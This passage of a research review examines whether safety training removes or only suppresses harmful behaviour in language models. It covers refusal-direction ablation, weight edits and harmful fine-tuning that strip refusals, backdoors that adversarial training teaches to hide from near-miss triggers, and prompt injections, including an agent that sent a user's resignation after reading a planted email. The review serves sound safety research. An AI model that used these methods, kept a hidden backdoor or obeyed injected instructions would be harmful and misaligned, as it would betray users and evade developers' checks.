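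Drift may matter more when someone fine-tunes a finished model on harmful examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that preserves the geometry of refusal during such training, and tests it with only 10 harmful examples. The defence made Llama less accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 67.0%, compared with 76.0% after ordinary LoRA training. Even if drift accompanies a loss of safety during harmful fine-tuning, it need not do so during the original refusal training, where the directions also change because the model is learning to refuse.

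### When ablation increases refusal

Lan and colleagues also removed the selected direction while the model generated its answers. This made the R2D2 model refuse more, whereas in Arditi and colleagues' experiments it made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the results at step 500, including the removal of the top three components at the selected layer.

| Model at step 500 | Success of fixed GCG attacks (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
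|---|---|---|
| R2D2, unchanged | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| R2D2, one direction removed | 0.3 | 36.4 |
| R2D2, three directions removed | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| Supervised, unchanged | 57.8 | 7.6 |
| Supervised, one direction removed | 56.6 | 7.2 |
| Supervised, three directions removed | 48.8 | 10.0 |

The printed rates suggest that the unchanged models faced 400 attacks and the edited ones 320, since 0.31% is one success in 320. The drop for R2D2 at step 500 is too large for this difference to explain. Against the unchanged model, 100 attacks succeeded. Even if all 80 of the missing attacks were among them, at least 20 of the remaining 320 attacks also succeeded.

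The constant $b$ in the theory section offers a simple explanation. Adversarial training there moved the boundary towards harmless prompts by adding 1.2 to every score. Ablating the whole difference between harmful and harmless prompts leaves only that constant, so both score 1.2 and the model refuses both. A chat model that answers by default and refuses only when it detects harm has a negative constant, so the same ablation makes it answer both. R2D2 refused everything for its first hundred steps and only later learned which prompts to answer. If refusing remained its default, the ablation would make it refuse both kinds of prompt again.

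This would also explain why, with three directions removed, the share of ordinary requests that received an at least partly helpful answer fell from 86.7% to 38.3%. Removing one direction stopped nearly all the attacks with a smaller rise in over-refusal. Lan and colleagues had not optimised the attack strings against the edited model, so a small change to the activations may have been enough to make them fail.

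Removing three directions from the step 50 model cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 100% to zero without letting any attack succeed, but all of the model's answers to ordinary requests were empty or meaningless. A test that counts only refusals would have missed this. The same risk applies to Abbas and colleagues' refusal rates, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

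These experiments don't separate a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Chua and colleagues found jailbreaks that suppress only one of the two, and a difference between harmful and safe prompts may contain both. The selected direction in layer 24 could therefore represent something different from the one in layer 0.

### Smaller circuits in GPT-2

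Neither study of refusal compares models that differ only in the attacker. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, makes that comparison for a different behaviour, in models that never learned to refuse. Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text. One copy trained normally, and the other six trained under embedding attacks of different strengths. All seven saw the same text in the same order for the same number of steps.

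The behaviour he studied is indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the key to", the model should continue with "Anna". All seven models managed this on at least 99.4% of the prompts. Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the answer, the set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to produce it. He ranked the connections by an estimate of their importance, restored the top $k$ to their normal values and gave all the others their values from a prompt with the names swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

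$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

where $Y$ is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name. If $Y$ is 4 for the normal prompt, −4 for the swapped one and 3.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90%.

| Training | Connections for 70% faithfulness | For 85% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
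| With the strongest attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Reproducing the normal model's behaviour almost completely required half of the network's 32,491 connections, compared with about 6% for the adversarially trained model. The same pattern held when reproducing 90% and 95% of the behaviour for all four models that passed Elimadi's test of genuine robustness, and for another pair trained on different web text. Elimadi also used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At the positions that matter for this task, the adversarially trained model had 1,196 active features and the normal model had 1,612.

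For this behaviour, adversarial training made the computation more compact. This counts against the idea that training with an attacker generally spreads a behaviour out, but doesn't quite refute it. A circuit's size is a measure of how many connections are enough to produce the behaviour, and a model may have a small sufficient circuit and several backups. Elimadi checked for backups only in much smaller circuits, far below the 90% level.

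The method could also favour the adversarially trained models. It ranks connections by their gradients, which adversarial training tends to make better behaved, so it may have found the right connections more easily in those models. The normal model's true circuit may therefore be smaller than 16,000 connections. At 70% faithfulness, the normal model needed fewer connections than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training also weakened the ability to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. The score on this task fell from 0.67 to 0.44, with the largest loss in the most robust model. Only the results on indirect object identification, where all the models performed equally well, therefore allow a fair comparison of circuit size.

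### Training against probes

A different kind of experiment uses an internal measure as the training signal. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It computes a score $z(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$, and a positive score means that the text is harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama-3-8B chat model whose refusals an earlier edit had removed, and an early version of Mistral-7B that never learned to refuse. At each step, the model writes answers and the probe scores every token $t$ of them. The model then trains to reduce

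$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\max\big(0,\,1+z(\mathbf{h}_t)\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and the KL term keeps predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. The training data contain no written refusals.

When the probe was frozen, the first term fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their mean StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* attributes this to the activations shifting across the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose the probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless ones −2. If the model moves all its activations by −4 along $\mathbf{w}$, the harmful answers score −2 and have no loss. The harmless ones now score −6, so the gap is still 4, and later layers can undo the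 shift and produce the same answers as before.

Updating the probe prevents this. After each training step, the program runs the same labelled answers through the current model and adjusts the probe to the new activations. In the example, it would raise $b$ by 4, and the harmful answers would have a high loss again. Training with the updated probe substantially reduced harmfulness and only slightly reduced general ability. The frozen and updated versions differ only in this adjustment, so comparing them isolates the effect of updating the probe. The comparison is similar to the one between fixed and renewed attacks, except that here the detector, rather than the attacker, adapts to the model.

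New probes trained on the finished models could still detect harmful answers. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.87 after training against an updated linear probe. For Llama, the values were 0.89 and 0.90. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy after training against toxic language. A developer who trains against a probe can therefore still monitor the model with a new one.

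The AUROC can't be used to tell which model is safe, because a model that complied with harmful requests and one that had largely stopped doing so scored almost the same. How clearly a model represents harm therefore doesn't show whether it will refuse harmful requests.

Directional ablation, which removes refusal directions, had little effect on the models trained against updated probes, but these models had little refusal to remove. Ablation changed their StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while it raised the score of the normal Llama-3-8B chat model from 0.09 to 0.76. At most 1% of the probe-trained models' answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Asked for instructions to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. A fair test would find and ablate the direction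 that makes the model misread harmful requests or answer them with broken text.

The comparison with DPO gave mixed results against prompt attacks. On Mistral, training against updated probes gave lower harm scores than DPO under both GCG and prefilling. On Llama, DPO was best under GCG, but the probe-trained models were much better under prefilling. None of these attacks targeted the probe training.

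### Do any of these measures predict robustness?

The most promising candidate is Elimadi's measure of how steeply the variance of the residual stream declines from its largest component to its smaller ones. In his seven GPT-2 models, the decline became steeper as the attacks in training became stronger and the models more robust. But all the adversarially trained models came from one recipe at different strengths, so the measure may only reflect how much the attacker changed the training. It would be useful to an evaluator only if it also ranked models trained by different methods by their robustness.

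For refusal, none of the measures has passed such a test. In the R2D2 run, the effective rank barely changed while the success rate of new GCG attacks rose from 0% to 61.3%. The angles put R2D2 and supervised training in the wrong order. Concentration did better, since models more often kept refusing after their own direction was ablated when the first component explained less. But that relation did not hold in Abbas and colleagues' experiment when they used a stronger direction from another model, and they did not test any prompt attacks.

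Concentration also depends on the training data, not only on the presence of an attacker. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a larger proportion of safety examples in supervised training concentrates the variance of the residual stream on fewer components. They attribute this to the repetitive wording of safety data, in which pairs of neighbouring words are about a quarter as varied as in general instructions. R2D2 always trains on the same stock refusal, so measuring concentration in an R2D2 model would not separate the effect of its attacks from the effect of wording that Labunets found.

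Measures built on a single average direction may also miss part of the mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They argue that several directions, some independent of one another, can control refusal. A model could then keep refusing after losing its average direction, or stop refusing because of a change in a direction that the average doesn't reveal.

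Evaluators can't yet replace attacks with measurements of a model's activations. Establishing a useful measure would take a larger set of models, all trained from one base on the same harmful prompts but with varied refusals. Some would be trained without an attacker and others against different attackers, and all would need to refuse harmless requests at similar rates. Researchers would have to compute the measure before running any attacks, then check whether it predicts which models best withstand several adaptive attacks and the strongest available ablation.

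## Tests of whether harmful behaviour was removed or suppressed

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still have the capabilities it needs to comply with harmful requests. Training has merely suppressed a behaviour if a small change restores it, and has removed it if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it for the first time. To find out which has happened, experimenters can plant a bad behaviour in a model and check whether safety training removes it, or measure how much further training or editing it takes to restore harmful behaviour in a finished model.

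### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known test of whether training removes harmful behaviour or only suppresses it, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues later reported that adversarial training often left this backdoor in place and could even strengthen it.

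Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. Suppose the model behaves harmfully whenever an internal score for "the year is 2024" passes 5, and the real trigger scores 10. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger finds prompts that score 6 or 7. The model can learn to answer those safely by raising the threshold to 8. The real trigger still works, but near misses no longer reveal the backdoor, so the developer is less likely to find it. Supervised safety training can fail simply because the trigger never appears in the training prompts, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it.

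A backdoor's trigger works by changing the model's activations. An attacker who can change those activations directly doesn't have to find the trigger, because adding a vector to them may have the same effect on any prompt. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used untargeted LAT to remove backdoors without any examples that set them off.

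Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training on five models in which another group had used reinforcement learning to plant backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular keyword. The experimenters trained as if they didn't know the keywords and had only a general idea of the hidden behaviour, which they represented with a separate dataset of harmful and harmless answers. They trained one copy of each model with DPO to prefer the harmless answers. They trained another copy the same way while an attacker altered four hidden layers to make the harmful answers more likely. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five backdoors.

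| Trigger | Score with the trigger: original / DPO / DPO with LAT | Score without the trigger: original / DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 / −8.7 / 2.7 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 / −1.3 / 2.8 | 1.5 / 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 / −4.3 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 / −4.3 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 4.0 |

DPO alone improved three of these scores noticeably but left all four below zero, and it made the fifth backdoor slightly stronger. Adding the latent attacks raised every score much further. Both versions used the same data and number of training steps, so the attacks probably caused the larger gains, although they also added compute to each step.

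If training had removed a backdoor completely, its trigger would no longer affect the score. After LAT, the triggers still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points for three of the backdoors in the table, and by 3.9 for "ILoveAppleJuice". When the training prompts also contained a red team's guesses at the triggers, the drop shrank to less than one point for four of the five backdoors, but only to 3.4 for "ILoveAppleJuice".

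Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They didn't test the sleeper-agent models, and the backdoors in one study may have been more deeply embedded than those in the other. Targeted attacks also require a rough idea of the hidden behaviour. A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't guess what it does would have to train with untargeted attacks, which protected models much less well than targeted ones against some jailbreaks.

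### Knowledge that training was meant to erase

Some developers go beyond training a model to refuse and try to remove its dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, measures how much of that knowledge remains. Random guessing scores 25%. Experimenters then train the model a little more and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

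Sheshadri and colleagues compared two unlearning methods with and without LAT on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, and representation misdirection (RMU) replaces the activations on that text with random ones. The further training ran for at most 20 steps on the same two examples. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) repeated the RMU comparison on Llama-3-8B with a wider set of attacks. The table gives their result for the most effective attack that changed weights or activations, and its last row shows a method designed to resist such changes.

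| Method | WMDP subject and study | Before unlearning (%) | After unlearning (%) | After attempts to restore it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | biology, Sheshadri | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | biology, Sheshadri | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 |
| RMU | security, Sheshadri | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | security, Sheshadri | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| RMU | biology, Che | 70 | 26 | 57 |
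| RMU with LAT | biology, Che | 70 | 32 | 64 |
| Tamper-resistant training | biology, Che | 70 | 28 | 36 |

Sheshadri and colleagues report the share of the lost score that came back:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\text{score after further training}-\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after unlearning}}$$

The share of removed knowledge that the models regained averaged 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it, which the researchers take as a sign that LAT makes relearning harder. The table suggests a different explanation. After gradient ascent, the models regained 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it. After RMU, both versions regained 6.6. In these cases LAT had removed more knowledge to begin with, so the models regained a smaller share of it and ended with less knowledge, even though they regained at least as many points.

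In the experiment by Che and colleagues, even that advantage disappeared. The LAT version retained slightly more knowledge after unlearning and also had more after the attacks, which restored 84% of what it had lost, compared with 70% for plain RMU. The base model and attacks differed from Sheshadri's, so both results can be right, but together they give little reason to expect LAT to protect against relearning.

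Che and colleagues have stronger evidence that most of these methods only suppress knowledge. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. That step can't teach a model much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

### Losing refusals through further training

Refusals are at least as easy to undo. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with LoRA fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2023) did the same to GPT-3.5 through ordinary customer fine-tuning, with as few as 10 examples. Nothing since has overturned these results for models whose owners can train them freely. They fit the finding that refusal training makes only small changes to the weights, since small changes should be easy to reverse.

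Even harmless data can have the same effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 in which refusals fell sharply within five training steps on ordinary instructions. It also reports its own comparison on two small chat models, in which a judge model rated the answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

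| Further training data | Qwen3-1.7B: LoRA / full | Llama-3.2-3B: LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
| 100 random ordinary instructions | 2.68 / 2.92 | 1.31 / 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |
| 100 ordinary instructions chosen for their gradients | 3.15 / 3.68 | 1.18 / 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 / 3.86 | 2.46 / 3.65 |
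| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 / 3.98 | 4.89 / 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety nearly as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Llama hardly changed when fine-tuned on the same problems with a LoRA adapter. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of Llama's scores fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10. The effect of harmless data therefore depends heavily on the model and on how many weights are trained. Openly harmful data made both models unsafe, with or without LoRA.

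### Why harmless data can do this

Springer and colleagues first explain why the effect is puzzling. Near the original weights, the damage to refusals depends on the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ approximately as

$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where damage means the KL divergence between the old and new answers to safety prompts. The Fisher matrix $F$ records how strongly those answers react to a change in each direction. Measured on 100 safe answers, it was large in only a few directions. If refusals depended on 100 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random change would have only about one ten-millionth of its squared length in them and should do almost no harm.

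Fine-tuning isn't random, however, and its path through the space of weights bends. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, the weights after training for a short time $t$ have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+\dots$$

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions while the second, which describes the bend, leads into them. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the bend in those directions, with each one weighted by its sensitivity. The weighted movement is then $\gamma t^2/2$, so the formula for the damage gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. This could explain why a model seems stable for a while and then fails quickly, and why defences that only steer the first steps away from the sensitive directions don't last.

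Under these conditions, a bend can cause damage but doesn't have to, although Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable. Their argument has a gap because the quadratic formula ignores errors of order $t^3$, which can be larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. Suppose refusals depend only on $w-v^2$, where $v$ and $w$ are weights that both start at zero. At the start, $w$ is the only sensitive direction. A path with $v=t$ and $w=t^2$ bends into that direction, as the theory requires, but $w-v^2$ stays at zero and the refusals don't change.

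Their experiments also don't test the fourth power. They measured how much the weight change at the end of each training run overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for harmful data and bad advice than for ordinary data. It didn't stand out for the ordinary instructions chosen for their gradients, even though these did great damage. With LoRA, the overlap didn't track harmfulness.

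*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a September preprint, argues that further training damages only the connection from the model's representation of harm to its output, not the representation itself. It reports that safety training leaves the internal geometry relatively flat and stable, and that harmless fine-tuning preserves the representation but disturbs the late MLPs, which turn it into a refusal or an answer. It also reports that a few outlying training examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to break refusals, but that refusals also broke without them, which challenges the popular explanation that such examples are the cause.

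*RefusalGuard* describes more extensive damage, though after harmful training. It takes a small set of refusal directions from the original Llama-3.1-8B chat model, finds the corresponding set again as training proceeds, and measures

$$\text{drift}=1-\frac1k\,\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*$$

where the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are the $k$ directions before and after training step $t$. If one of two directions stays put and the other turns by 60 degrees, the drift is 1 − (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25. During training on 10 harmful examples, the drift rose together with the attack success rate, and harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less.

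However, drift need not be the cause. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples while holding the overall movement of their activations nearly constant. The share of harmful answers still rose from 12% to 59%. When they limited the movement of the weights instead, the share rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600, although the distance from the original weights hardly changed. Training only in a randomly chosen, very narrow set of directions also restored harmful answers in every trial. These limits applied to the weights or activations as a whole, so the refusal directions may still have turned. But blocking one route back to harmful behaviour evidently leaves many others open.

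Lu, Sha and colleagues found that several published defences held at first and then failed as training continued. Their own defence adds a loss that keeps the last hidden state on a few harmful prompts close to its original value. When one in ten training examples was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 70.7% of the time on average after ordinary fine-tuning. A defence that limits how far the first tokens of an answer can change reduced this to 25.1%, and the new loss reduced it to 5.7%. Like *RefusalGuard*, this helps a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the training code, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the extra loss out.

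### The same further training for both kinds of model

A useful way to choose between supervised and adversarial training is to give both kinds of model the same further training. Che and colleagues did this with eight versions of Llama-3-8B that their developers had trained to refuse. These included the LAT model of Sheshadri and colleagues, its control trained without an attacker, the original chat model, two more with ordinary refusal training, a circuit-breaker model and a tamper-resistant model.

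Fine-tuning on harmful answers lasted between 2 and 16 steps. Che and colleagues conclude that all the safety methods were vulnerable to tampering, including adversarial training against prompts or activations. According to the theory section, a model also trained against harmful answers should take longer to reverse. Both the LAT model and its control had such training, but they were still vulnerable. All eight models were built from the same base model, so other base models might behave differently.

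The same study suggests why resistance to prompts is a poor guide to whether harmful behaviour was removed or suppressed. Across 65 models that had undergone unlearning, the success rates of different prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Attacks on weights and activations correlated less strongly, and a statistical summary of all the results separated harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. Resistance to one prompt attack therefore predicts resistance to another better than it predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

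Fine-tuning also gave a useful upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute added a prompt attack that the other researchers hadn't seen, this still held for 60 models. A tampering test can therefore help a developer estimate how badly an unknown prompt might break a model, even if the developer never intends to release the weights.

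### Training against changes to the weights

Tamper-resistant training puts the missing attacker into the objective. Before each update, the program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how harmful it has become. In outline, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(A_k(\theta))\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

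where $A_k(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attacker $A$ has trained them for $k$ steps. The attacker here changes the weights instead of the prompt or the activations, so the objective rewards a starting point from which harmful training makes slow progress. It is also expensive. With the settings that Che and colleagues used, each training step needs 16 steps of simulated attack.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known version, called TAR, for both refusals and dangerous knowledge, and claimed that it was the first method to withstand rigorous tests of this kind. The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues support part of that claim. In the earlier table, the TAR model recovered only 8 points, while the two RMU models recovered 31 and 32. But the TAR model could barely write, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for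 the original model.

Che and colleagues therefore consider TAR's resistance unremarkable. That may be too harsh, because another unlearning method in the same comparison left its model just as incoherent (1.3 on MT-Bench), and that model's biology score still rose from 25% to 67% under attack. Incoherence alone doesn't explain why TAR resisted the attacks, so training against simulated attacks probably did make relearning harder, though it left the model too incoherent for any developer to use. The attacks lasted at most 50 steps, and the results of Lu, Sha and colleagues give reason not to trust a defence that has survived only a short attack. The TAR model was also among those whose refusals proved vulnerable.

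These experiments give no good evidence that training against prompts or activations gives any of the protection TAR is designed to provide. LAT's apparent advantage in relearning came from a lower starting point and was absent in the repeat experiment.

### Trained defences under ablation and weight edits

Ablation and direct weight edits change a finished model without any training. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared several trained defences under both. For Llama-3-8B, they used models that other groups had released. One was trained with RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations, as circuit breakers do. A program searched for the weight edits by trying different combinations of directions and strengths, and the table gives the most successful of 200 attempts.

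| Training of Llama-3-8B | ASR after ablation (%) | ASR after weight edits (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |

All four defences appeared very effective under plain ablation. Under the weight edits, LAT and ReFAT did hardly better than the original model, so they had neither removed the ability to comply nor made it hard to elicit. ReFAT trains against ablation, and a search over other edits soon found one that this training didn't cover. Circuit breakers and RepBend, which directly shape the activations on harmful text, held up much better. The comparison includes no supervised model trained on matching data, so it can't isolate the attacker's contribution in LAT or ReFAT.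 Yu and colleagues included such a control and found a large benefit from ReFAT under plain ablation.

Heavy over-refusal may explain part of the pattern. The LAT model answered only a fifth of the harmless XSTest prompts in this test. A model that refuses by default may keep refusing under ablation, as R2D2 did when Lan and colleagues tested it. A search that also varies the strength of the edit can go further than ablation and overcome this default. But Yu and colleagues found that apparently the same LAT model answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, so its true over-refusal rate is unknown.

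Muhamed and colleagues also let the attacker ablate one direction, compute a new one from the altered model, and repeat this up to eight times. The highest success rates were 58% for RepBend, 60% for ReFAT and 75% for circuit breakers. ReFAT was probably less robust than its figure implies, because ablation damaged its ability to write. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.4 to 2.5 after the first ablation, so many of the answers that didn't count as harmful were probably just poor text. Abbas and colleagues found that a direction taken from another model can do more damage than a model's own. Both results suggest that removing a single direction is a weak test of a defence.

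The rankings of the defences also changed with the base model. Muhamed and colleagues trained the defences themselves on five other models, trying only three to five settings for each, which may have put methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. On Mistral-7B, plain ablation succeeded 4.2% of the time against LAT and 57.6% against ReFAT, whereas Yu and colleagues had measured 21.1% for ReFAT on a Mistral model. On GLM-4-9B, ablation succeeded more than half the time against LAT and ReFAT but only 6.5% of the time against circuit breakers. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 77.6% of the time against circuit breakers and 0% against LAT, but the LAT model also answered none of the harmless XSTest prompts.

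## Evidence from deployed systems and outside red teams

Google and OpenAI both report using adversarial training in deployed products, mostly against prompt injection rather than harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the model an instruction that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if it is hidden in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page.

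Resisting a prompt injection is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. "Delete this folder" is a reasonable instruction from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page, so the model has to consider where an instruction came from, often more than what it asks for. The model should usually ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task rather than refuse. A model could resist injections very well and still tell a user how to build a weapon.

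### Gemini under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ignore injected instructions, using a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Replayed attacks succeeded 92% of the time before this training and 18% after, but one adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model. The before and after figures come from Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, which differ in more than this training, so the drop under replayed attacks may have other causes.

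Adding a warning lowered the same adaptive attack's success rate by 88 points, to 6.2%. Training alone could have lowered it by at most 5.4 points. The warning may have worked so well only because training had prepared the model for it, but a developer who saw only the 6.2% would probably give the training too much credit.

Gemini's failure under adaptive attack is typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that developers can't fix indirect injection once and then stop working on it.

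### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

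OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks it was failing to resist and released the new version to all users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. The announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

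### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI has published much fuller results for a related method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize the system message, then the developer, the user and tool outputs. Let $R_i$ be the set of answers that the $i$-th role's instructions allow, and let $A_0$ be the set of all possible answers. After considering role $i$, the model may give any answer in $A_i=A_{i-1}\cap R_i$. If that set is empty, the model ignores role $i$'s instructions and keeps $A_i=A_{i-1}$.

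Suppose the developer requires every answer to be valid JSON, a data format. If the user asks for the word "kiwi", the model can and should follow both instructions. If the user demands plain prose, no answer can follow both, so the model should ignore the user's demand.

During training, a second model with its safeguards removed, the attacker, writes the conflicting message. It tests several versions on the current defender and submits the best one it has found when its budget runs out. The defender then answers several times, a short program checks each answer against the higher-priority instruction, and reinforcement learning makes the correct answers more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving.

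Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the model before and after this training. The attackers could revise their prompts as often as they liked and usually competed for a share of $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks before the training and 11.7% after, even though they made more attempts on the trained model (52 per task compared with 33). This is stronger evidence than the Gemini figures, because the attacks were adaptive and the two models differ only in the added training. Isolating the contribution of the attacker used in training would require a third model, trained on the same tasks with fixed attacks. The human attackers were also given only tasks of the 19 types used in training.

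The training data included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden. When Guo and colleagues left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The theory section predicts these drops, since harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones do the most to keep the boundary from shifting. Even with these examples included, training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

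The same experiment provides rare evidence of a link between injections and refusals. If the system message contains a safety policy, a user's harmful request conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. With such a policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after training, although none of the adversarial training tasks asked for harmful content of the usual kind. The model was presumably following the policy more closely, so the gain may not carry over to system messages without one.

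### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, also called GPT-Red, against a varied population of defenders that train at the same time. The attacker can change only a single tool response or a few unimportant files, and it earns reward only if it stays within these limits and achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

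Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Liu and colleagues found something similar when their defender never changed. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied. In a smaller experiment on the *IH-Challenge* tasks, a defender that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than defenders that trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test its attacks first. This comparison isolates the benefit of letting the attacker learn, but every defender trained against some attacker, so it again doesn't show how plain supervised training would perform.

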